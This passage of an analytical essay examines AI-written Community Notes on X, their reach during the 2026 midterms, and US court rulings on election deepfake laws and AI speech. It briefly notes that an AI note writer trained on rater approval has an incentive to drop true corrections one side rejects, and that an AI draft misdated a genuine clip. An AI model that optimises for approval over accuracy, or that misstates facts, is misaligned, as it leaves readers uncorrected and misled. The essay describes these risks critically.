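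AI notes could also discourage volunteers. In June, 42 per cent of posts with a displayed note had notes only from AI. Miller and colleagues think human contributors saw the AI note, found it good enough and didn't write another. That saves effort, but some volunteers might eventually stop writing. The totals suggest this has not happened on a large scale. X displayed 86 per cent more notes a day in September 2026 than just before AI writers arrived. If the Community Writer still had its June share of 52 per cent, everyone else's output had fallen by about a tenth.

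#### A field test of AI notes

Li and Bakker built an AI writer and ran it on X for three months from November 2025. It published 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. The AI did worse on the simplest measure, the share of notes that X displayed, with 13.07 per cent compared with 18.02 per cent for the human notes.

Much of this gap probably comes from timing. At that stage, X let AI writers write notes on a post only after enough users had flagged it, so when a post had both kinds of note, the human note usually came first. The median AI note collected 22 ratings and the median human note 51. Under the scoring formula, a note with average support of 0.5 scores about 0.36 with 22 ratings and 0.43 with 51, so equally good notes would fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

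In individual ratings, however, neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI's notes about 0.10 higher than human ones on a scale from 0 to 1, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. When Li and Bakker counted only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI's notes again had higher helpfulness scores, 0.21 compared with 0.18. The advantage was largest for health claims and conspiracy theories, where good sources exist, and small or absent for posts about AI-generated content.

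These results support using AI to write notes, although Li and Bakker were evaluating their own system. They also show how a better correction can reach fewer people because it arrives later.

#### Notes that people and Grok write together

In February 2026 X introduced notes that Grok drafts and then revises in response to contributors' suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analysed 19,146 versions of such notes. Grok was most likely to adopt factual corrections and additional context, and rarely adopted opinions about whether a post needed a note. The feedback made the notes more helpful, especially when somebody challenged the draft's main claim.

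Notes written jointly by people and AI come close to what Mill hoped for from discussion, since people who saw an error pointed it out and the text improved. But X displayed these notes less often than notes written by people or AI alone, mainly because too few contributors took part. The joint notes tended to cover posts that had no other notes, so they may still have been useful.

#### Approval and truth

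The Community Writer learns from past ratings at almost every stage. It picks posts that are likely to get a displayed note, drafts in a style that raters have liked, and withdraws notes that get poor early ratings. This avoids wasting volunteers' time, but approval from both sides is not the same as accuracy. If one side reliably rejects a certain kind of true correction, this training gives the system an incentive to stop proposing it. A larger share of its notes will then be displayed, while the falsehoods those corrections would have addressed go unanswered.

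AI writers also make mistakes. After the "No Kings" protests of October 2025, one proposed a note that wrongly dated a genuine, recent clip of a large crowd in Boston to 2017. Raters never approved the note, but screenshots of the draft spread, and Senator Ted Cruz relied on it in a post he later deleted (Columbia Journalism Review). X could reduce this risk by making drafts harder to mistake for finished notes, but some will leak as long as thousands of volunteers can read them.

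### The 2026 midterms

Community Notes covered false election claims poorly even with extra notes from AI. In October 2026 NewsGuard, which rates the credibility of news sites, reported that 93.1 per cent of a sample of X posts spreading falsehoods about the coming midterms had no note. Only 13 posts had one, which implies a sample of about 190. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) adds that posts spreading 23 of the 27 falsehoods went unflagged. One commentator had falsely claimed that New York and California had made it illegal for voters to show identification. Musk, who has 241.5 million followers, had promoted at least four of the false claims, and none of those posts carried a note.

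The figure covers only posts that NewsGuard selected, and it doesn't show whether anyone had proposed a note. In an earlier study in 2024, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had sued, examined 283 misleading posts about the American election. On 209 of them (74 per cent), X was not displaying accurate notes that users had proposed, according to Fortune (2024). The two studies used different samples, so they can't show whether coverage got worse. Science Feedback's *Despite Community Notes, most content reviewed by fact-checkers in Europe goes unaddressed* also found inadequate coverage in at least some EU countries around the 2024 European Parliament election.

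*I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) shows what delays corrections. Renée DiResta, who has studied election rumours for several election cycles, built an AI writer to answer them. Her bot's first difficulty was finding the facts. Many state and local government websites block automated visitors, and election officials often reply to rumours on social media, where the bot has to pay to read their posts. It therefore has to wait until a journalist or fact-checker repeats what the official said. A new rumour about a video from a counting room is even harder to correct, because somebody has to find out what happened, and on election day the people who know are busy running the election.

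DiResta found that an accurate, neutrally worded note may never be published because raters don't approve it. Her clearest example comes from the 2026 election for mayor of Los Angeles. A right-wing influencer posted a screenshot of the Associated Press's results page taken in the middle of an update, and others, including Musk, treated the changing numbers as proof that officials were rigging the count against the candidate Spencer Pratt. One version of the claim was that Pratt had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes.

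In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, DiResta reports that people and AI systems both proposed notes on a claim about the election, but none reached the required agreement among raters. County records contradicted the claim, the Associated Press explained how its page worked, and a federal prosecutor looked into the claim and found nothing. DiResta points out that "no consensus" suggests that the evidence is unclear, when only the raters were divided.

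The Los Angeles corrections had willing writers and good evidence, so faster drafting or better sources would not have helped. The bridging algorithm withheld them because it is designed to withhold any note that one side rejects. This rule protects readers from partisan notes, but it also lets a large enough group of people who believe a claim block its correction for everyone, including uncommitted readers who might have accepted it. The system is therefore weak on claims of election fraud, the claims Meiklejohn would most have wanted voters to hear answered.

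### X as owner of the largest writer

DiResta also found that X runs the six AI writers that dominate Community Notes. Indicator, whose *AI Community Notes tracker* follows AI's share of the notes, has reported that eight bots write half of them. Community Notes began as a way to take decisions away from the company, but most of the notes it displays now come from the company's software. X's owner also spreads some of the claims that need correcting.

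AI-written notes are subject to real safeguards. Miller and colleagues say the Community Writer runs outside the company's internal systems and has to pass the same tests and obey the same quotas as anyone else's bot. X labels its notes as AI-written for raters. The team has released the writer's code and instructions, and X publishes its scoring code and the ratings. De and colleagues, working outside the company, ran the official scoring code on the entire public record, which nobody could do with Meta's notes. The most important safeguard is that people still vote, so the company can't display a false note just by having its software write one.

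These safeguards are better at catching bad notes than missing ones, because raters can only judge notes that have been proposed. If Grok were slightly less likely to correct one party's politicians, some notes would be missing, and the released instructions might not reveal the bias, because it would be in the trained model. An outsider could look for it by comparing the Community Writer's choices with those of human writers on the same posts. Human contributors and rival bots can also supply missing notes. Of the posts with displayed notes, 30 per cent had no AI proposal, so humans wrote those notes.

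Outside developers' bots are at a disadvantage to X's own AI note writer, though. X forbids developers to use its content to train large general-purpose models, while its own writer uses a version of Grok with extra training on Community Notes data. DiResta complains that an independent developer has to pay to correct lies that other people are paid to post.

The human vote is also vulnerable to organised campaigns. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that raters approved about three hours after a contributor proposed it. The account it corrected, Shadow of Ezra, then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to vote the note down. The note disappeared from public view after about a day. Researchers at Columbia's Tow Center found at least twenty similar appeals by that channel and one other. Laprevotte cites simulations in which a coordinated 5 to 20 per cent of raters could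 suppress helpful notes of their choice, and other work showing that accounts can get a note approved by faking agreement between the two sides. So far, organised raters are a better-documented threat to Community Notes than interference by X.

### Publishing notes by precedent

Laprevotte proposes comparing each new note with notes that X has already displayed, and publishing it if its ratings are at least as good. This is meant to get more notes published without asking for more ratings. The comparison uses only the ratings and ignores the notes' subjects.

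The rule uses eight figures for each note, four for each side of the political divide: how strongly raters on that side support the note, how strongly they oppose it, how many have rated it, and how many of those raters come from the far end of the spectrum. X would publish the note if it met four conditions.

1. It does at least as well on all eight figures as five notes that X has already displayed.
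2. No note that X has rejected does at least as well as it on all eight.
3. Its total support reaches a fixed minimum, equivalent to about eight typical ratings.
4. All of this would still be true after one more strongly negative rating.

Laprevotte tested the rule on 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026. X had displayed 91,670 of them. The rule would have published 105,019, including 35,945 that X never displayed. If X kept its present system and added the rule, it would display 39 per cent more notes. To judge the quality of the extra notes, Laprevotte used ratings from contributors to whom X had shown notes at random. They rated the extra notes helpful 85.8 per cent of the time, slightly below the 90.8 per cent for all the notes X displayed.

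The rule is only modestly faster than X's system. When both would publish a note, the rule publishes it a median of 0.9 hours sooner. The mean is 9.3 hours because X takes very long to publish some notes. For those notes, the rule could prevent a meaningful share of the reposts.

The rule would make it harder for manipulators to suppress notes but easier to push them through. In Laprevotte's tests, a single established account could suppress 24.4 per cent of the notes it targeted under the present system, but only 5.6 per cent with the rule added. Five accounts working together could push through 4.0 per cent of their chosen notes under the present system and 17.7 per cent with the rule. The rule could also publish notes too early, since about a third of those it admitted before their status became final would no longer have qualified by then. X could keep checking them and withdraw the ones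 that fail, which would leave about 22,000 of the added notes. Because the test replayed old ratings, it can't show how people would have voted once the notes were public.

The rule looks worth trying for the many neglected notes. It would probably not have published the notes on the Los Angeles count, because it still requires support from both sides and counts strong opposition against a note. X could display those corrections only if someone other than its raters, such as election officials or the professional fact-checkers Meta dropped, decided they were right.

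## How courts apply the argument to deepfakes and AI

A state that bans deceptive AI videos of candidates can expect a lawsuit in which American judges will usually ask why answering the videos would not be enough. Brandeis recommended more speech as the remedy for falsehood when there was time for it. Courts have since made that advice part of a legal test, which laws in California, Hawaii and Montana failed between August 2025 and September 2026.

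### *United States v. Alvarez*

In 2007 Xavier Alvarez, a new member of a California water board, falsely told a public meeting that he was a retired marine and held the Medal of Honor, the country's highest military decoration. Prosecutors charged him under the Stolen Valor Act, which made it a crime to lie about receiving a military medal. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck the act down by six votes to three, but no opinion had majority support.

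Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote the plurality opinion for four justices. The government had argued that false statements deserve no protection. Kennedy replied that the traditional exceptions for lies, such as fraud and defamation, require more than falsehood, usually harm to somebody. Outside those exceptions, a law that restricts speech because of its content has to pass a very demanding test, which courts now usually call strict scrutiny and apply in three steps.

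1. The state must have a compelling interest, such as fair elections.
2. The restriction must be necessary to protect that interest.
3. If a less restrictive alternative would protect it, the state must use the alternative.

Kennedy accepted that the government had a strong interest in protecting the honour of its medals, but he found that it had not shown why counterspeech would fail to do so. The public had already ridiculed Alvarez for his lie, and the government could put a list of recipients online for anyone to check. "The remedy for speech that is false is speech that is true," Kennedy wrote, citing Brandeis's opinion in *Whitney*.

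Counterspeech is less restrictive because the speaker stays free to talk, but it is an alternative only if it works. It probably would work here, because the lie concerned a single fact, an official record could settle it, and nobody was likely to be harmed before someone checked. A fake video of a candidate released just before an election may meet none of these conditions.

Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justice Elena Kagan, agreed with the result but used a less strict test, which asks whether a law harms speech out of proportion to its benefits. He thought lies about easily checked facts needed less protection than claims about history or religion. He still found the act too broad, because it covered boasts in a bar as well as lies that did real damage. He said political lies are more likely than social ones to change what people do, but that prosecuting politicians for lying is also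 more dangerous. In 2013 Congress followed his suggestion of a narrower law and limited the crime to lying about medals to obtain money or another tangible benefit.

Justice Samuel Alito dissented with two colleagues. He thought lies about medals had no value, and that counterspeech could not remedy them because the government's records were too incomplete to produce a full list of recipients. But he also thought it dangerous to let the state decide what is true about history, science and other public matters. All nine justices therefore distrusted the state as a judge of truth to some degree, but they disagreed about whether that distrust should extend to a fact as plain as who holds a medal.

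When no opinion has a majority, lower courts normally follow the narrowest one that supports the result, which here would be Breyer's. His opinion has not helped states much with deepfakes, because courts apply strict scrutiny to most laws that restrict political speech by its content.

### California and "Community Notes and Grok"

The table lists the main recent rulings on election deepfakes.

| Law | What it restricted | Outcome | Main ground |
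|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2655 | Platforms that left deceptive election content up or unlabelled | Struck down, August 2025 | Section 230, a federal statute |
| California AB 2839 | People who distributed such content | Blocked for the plaintiffs, August 2025 | First Amendment |
| Hawaii Act 191 | People who distributed it without a disclaimer | Struck down, January 2026 | First Amendment |
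| Minnesota's 2023 law | People who spread deepfakes within 90 days before an election | Still in force, February 2026 | The challenger sued for an early block too late |
| Montana SB 25 | Negative AI-made ads without a disclaimer | Blocked for the plaintiffs, September 2026 | First Amendment |

An appeals court left Minnesota's ban on political deepfakes in place during a lawsuit because it saw no urgency, given that a state legislator had waited 16 months before asking a court to suspend the law (Bloomberg Law, *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit*, 2026).

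The California case, *Kohls v. Bonta*, began with a parody of a 2024 campaign advertisement. Christopher Kohls, who posts as "Mr Reagan", made it with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice. The state's AB 2839 prohibited realistic fakes likely to harm a candidate's reputation or chances, or to undermine confidence in an election's outcome. Anyone who received such a fake could sue. Satire was exempt only if it carried a disclaimer.

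In *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025), Judge John A. Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled for Kohls and two other plaintiffs on 29 August 2025. He accepted that California had a compelling interest. Before the 2024 New Hampshire primary, for example, robocalls in a voice like Joe Biden's had told people not to vote. But he considered AB 2839 viewpoint discrimination because it punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not those that helped one. He also found the law too vague. A fake video of a candidate calling for open borders might please her supporters and repel everyone else, so nobody could say in advance whether it would harm her.

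The two sides' experts disagreed about counterspeech. California's expert said that political deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too quickly for governments to counteract. The plaintiffs' expert answered that "Community Notes and Grok" were already "scalable solutions being adopted." Mendez concluded that California had offered "no substantial evidence" that less restrictive methods were unfeasible or ineffective.

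That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the expert's statement, which was at least some evidence, and Mendez did not explain why it was not enough. The plaintiffs' evidence was also about whether the tool is scalable and popular, which doesn't show that it reaches most viewers in time. In a sample of false posts about the 2026 midterms, more than nine in ten had no note, though Mendez could not have known that figure in 2025. But he only had to decide whether California had proved that the alternatives don't work, so he did not need to find that notes do.

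He also had other grounds. Existing laws on defamation, privacy and copyright already gave people some recourse against fakes, and California had not shown that these were inadequate. He suggested several narrower laws that might stand:

- a ban on false speech that actually causes voter interference, coercion or intimidation;
- a ban on demonstrably false statements about the time, date, place or manner of voting;
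- a law under which only candidates whom unprotected false speech had actually harmed could sue.

The second suggestion has support from the Supreme Court. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the majority said it did not doubt that a state may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting procedures. The objection based on distrust of the censor is also weakest against this kind of rule.

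Mendez also rejected the compulsory disclaimer. The law required it to be so large that it would often fill the screen, and he wrote that a label on satire "would kill the joke". He rejected California's comparison to the disclosure rules for campaign spending, which courts treat more leniently, because he thought creative work was different. This is a setback for anyone who hopes that Brandeis's disclosure remedy can replace bans on AI fakes. A platform that adds its own label avoids forcing the satirist to add one.

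### Hawaii and Montana

Hawaii's law applied for about nine months of each election year, from February until the general election. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii struck it down in *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). The satirical website The Babylon Bee brought the case with a local woman, Dawn O'Brien, who wanted to post AI images of the governor holding a sign that read "Satire and parody require labels".

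Both sides had asked for summary judgment, which lets a judge decide a case without a trial when no important fact is in dispute. Judge Shanlyn Park noted that a court at this stage "does not weigh the evidence". But she later found that counterspeech appeared to be a viable alternative "despite the competing evidence".

Hawaii's expert said that deepfakes are highly realistic and spread too fast to correct. The plaintiffs' expert replied that written misinformation is also convincing and spreads fast. This may undermine the case for singling out deepfakes, but it doesn't show that corrections work. The plaintiffs' expert also said that crowd-sourced fact-checking reduces engagement with falsehoods. That is true, but most of the sharing is usually over by the time a fact-check appears. This dispute seems like a reason to hold a trial.

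Hawaii might have lost anyway. Park also thought the state could teach people to recognise deepfakes. The state's own expert agreed that this would help but said it would cost more than a ban. Under Supreme Court precedent, a state may not restrict speech merely to save effort. But the expert conceded less than Park suggested, because education can help without working as well as a ban. Hawaii's weakest point was that it already punished people who knowingly spread false information about when, where or how to vote, and it offered no evidence that this law and defamation law were inadequate.

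In the Montana case, a political committee called Accountability in State Government mailed printed leaflets with AI-altered pictures of state legislators. Its lawyers write in the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen* (2026) that the pictures showed some candidates holding pride flags and wearing pronoun pins, and another pumping ten-dollar bills out of a petrol pump. The petrol pump picture was obviously fake, but a reader could easily believe that the candidates had really held pride flags.

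State senator Janet Ellis, the main sponsor of Montana's deepfake law, defended it by saying, "It just requires disclosure" (KTVQ, *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court*). But MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026) explains that campaigns could not run deepfake ads within 60 days of an election without the state's disclaimer, so the law barred the ads of any speaker who refused to include it.

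On 16 September 2026, Judge Susan Watters barred Montana from enforcing the law against the committee and its treasurer while the case continues. AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen* reports that she found the state had a compelling interest but had not narrowly tailored the law, as in the California and Hawaii cases. The state's election regulator had already said he would dismiss the complaints against the leaflets, but she held that this did not end the case. Montana can still enforce the law against everyone else. The leaflets also show a gap in the evidence from California, because Community Notes can't be attached to printed material.

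### The law aimed at platforms

California's other law, AB 2655, imposed duties on platforms with at least a million Californian users. According to the *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026), they had to remove or label deceptive election content and respond to users' reports within 36 hours. The trial court counted at least 866 candidates whom the law would cover in the 2026 election cycle.

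Mendez struck this law down too, but this time because it conflicted with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal statute that protects platforms from liability for publishing or removing what their users post. Federal law overrides state law, so he did not need to decide whether counterspeech would have been enough. People who cite the ruling as proof that courts trust counterspeech are misreading it. Congress could remove the obstacle by amending Section 230.

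California appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states (No. 25-6138). The Liberty Justice Center asked the court to hold that counterspeech "remains a viable and effective remedy", but the court could uphold the decision on Section 230 alone. The appeal appears to be pending as of December 2026.

### Who bears the risk of thin evidence

The rule that decided the First Amendment cases comes mainly from *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000). When a challenger proposes a plausible, less restrictive alternative, the government must prove it would be ineffective. The case concerned a law that kept poorly scrambled sexual channels off cable television during the day. The alternative was to let households ask for the channels to be blocked, and fewer than one in 200 had done so. The Supreme Court still ruled against the government, because low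 demand might mean few parents saw a problem or few had heard of the option.

By that reasoning, a state could not win just by showing that few false posts get a note. It would also need evidence that the uncorrected posts deceived people and that a better system of corrections would not help. That evidence is very hard to get, especially before an election.

Suppose ten states pass similar laws, and the evidence in each case is too thin to show whether counterspeech would have worked. In fact, it would have worked in four states and failed in six. If the state has the burden of proof, all ten laws fall, and voters in six states face deceptions without an effective answer. If the challenger has the burden, all ten stand, and speakers in four states needlessly lose some freedom. Putting the burden on the state is better only if a needless restriction does more than 1.5 times as much damage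 as an unanswered deception.

The example makes the states' case look stronger than it is, because it assumes that their laws work. An anonymous account abroad can ignore a Californian statute that a local satirist has to obey. The politicians who pass election laws are also among the people that fakes ridicule, so they have a motive to ban too much. Mill's argument also weighs against these laws. If a court strikes down a law that was needed, the resulting deceptions provide evidence for a better one, but speech that people withheld out of fear leaves little trace. States also have time to prepare, yet the record of Hawaii's law did not show that legislators had considered any alternative.

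The best argument for easing the state's burden is that platforms hold much of the evidence. A state cannot easily find out how many people saw a deepfake but never saw its correction. X has that data, but it also runs Community Notes and has the same owner as xAI, which makes Grok. The plaintiffs' expert offered Community Notes and Grok as the alternative. Judges could keep the presumption in favour of speech and still address this problem by requiring platforms to produce the data and by sending real disputes between experts to trial.

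The California and Hawaii rulings are weak evidence about whether counterspeech works. Their much stronger argument is distrust of the government as censor, which Mendez invoked when he quoted an earlier description of the First Amendment as "premised on mistrust of governmental power". But that distrust supports striking down a vague, months-long ban more than it does striking down every possible law. A law that covered only the last two days before a vote, and only fakes that a reasonable viewer would take as real, would come closer to Brandeis's exception for emergencies, and none of these judges had to rule on one like that.

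### Moderation by AI as expression

The First Amendment also protects the companies that rank and remove posts. In 2021, Florida and Texas passed laws that limited how large platforms could moderate users' speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But Justice Kagan, writing for the majority, said that a platform expresses itself when it compiles a feed according to its own content rules, much as a newspaper editor does. A state may not override those choices to produce the balance of opinions it prefers.

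The cases have moved slowly since. Masnick (2026) reports in *Judge Says Florida’s Social Media Law Is “Literally Impossible” To Obey* that a judge in June again described moderation as protected expression but sent Florida's case to trial.

Kagan did not rule on feeds that respond only to how users behave, with no content standards of their own. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a related doubt about platforms whose owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and let an LLM decide what is hateful. She asked whether any human being with First Amendment rights has then made an expressive choice. Alito had a similar worry about algorithms whose decisions even their programmers cannot explain.

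The answer probably depends on how much people decide beforehand. A removal under Meta's detailed rules resembles the work of an employee following an editor's instructions, even if nobody at Meta sees the post. A one-word instruction leaves the model far more to decide. X's ranking system falls between the two, because the company sets the weights but a trained model makes the predictions. A weight of 5 for a reply expresses a business preference, and it is unclear what else it expresses.

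If courts decided that such systems express nothing, states could regulate them much more freely. One state might require platforms to send corrections to everyone who saw a false post, while another might forbid platforms from removing election lies. Supporters of the first law therefore have reason to be wary of Barrett's doubt, since it could also allow the second.

### Whether AI output is protected speech

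The deepfake cases did not settle whether AI output is speech, because in each one a person used software as a tool and chose to publish the result. By contrast, usually no one reads a chatbot's answer before the user does.

A Florida mother sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, who had formed an attachment to one of its chatbots, killed himself. Judge Anne Conway's May 2025 ruling in the case was one of the first to consider whether a chatbot's output is speech. She said that, at that early stage, she was not prepared to hold that it is, but she allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech.

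Scholars also disagree about whether the First Amendment covers AI output. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in 2023 that it generally does, because people have a right to receive information and to use AI to create it. Peter Salib replied in 2024 that these outputs are not protected speech, because a chatbot has no rights and its developers don't know or intend most of what it will produce.

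The right to receive information is the stronger basis for protection. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask in writing before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the rights of the recipients, not those of the foreign governments that sent the mail. This fits Meiklejohn's view that what citizens hear matters most. Those who agree with Salib can answer that a right to receive information does not obviously include a right to receive whatever a product generates, however false or harmful.

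In the conspiracy experiments, an instruction to use only accurate arguments reduced GPT-4o's ability to mislead by about two-thirds. Whether a state could require every chatbot to follow such an instruction depends largely on whether AI output is protected speech. If it has no protection, courts might easily uphold the law, but they might also uphold one that made chatbots repeat the governor's view of the economy. If it has full protection, the state would have to show that counterspeech is not enough. Its case would be stronger than it is with deepfakes, because other people can see a false post and answer it, while a false statement in a private chatbot conversation reaches only the user, who may not know that it needs an answer.
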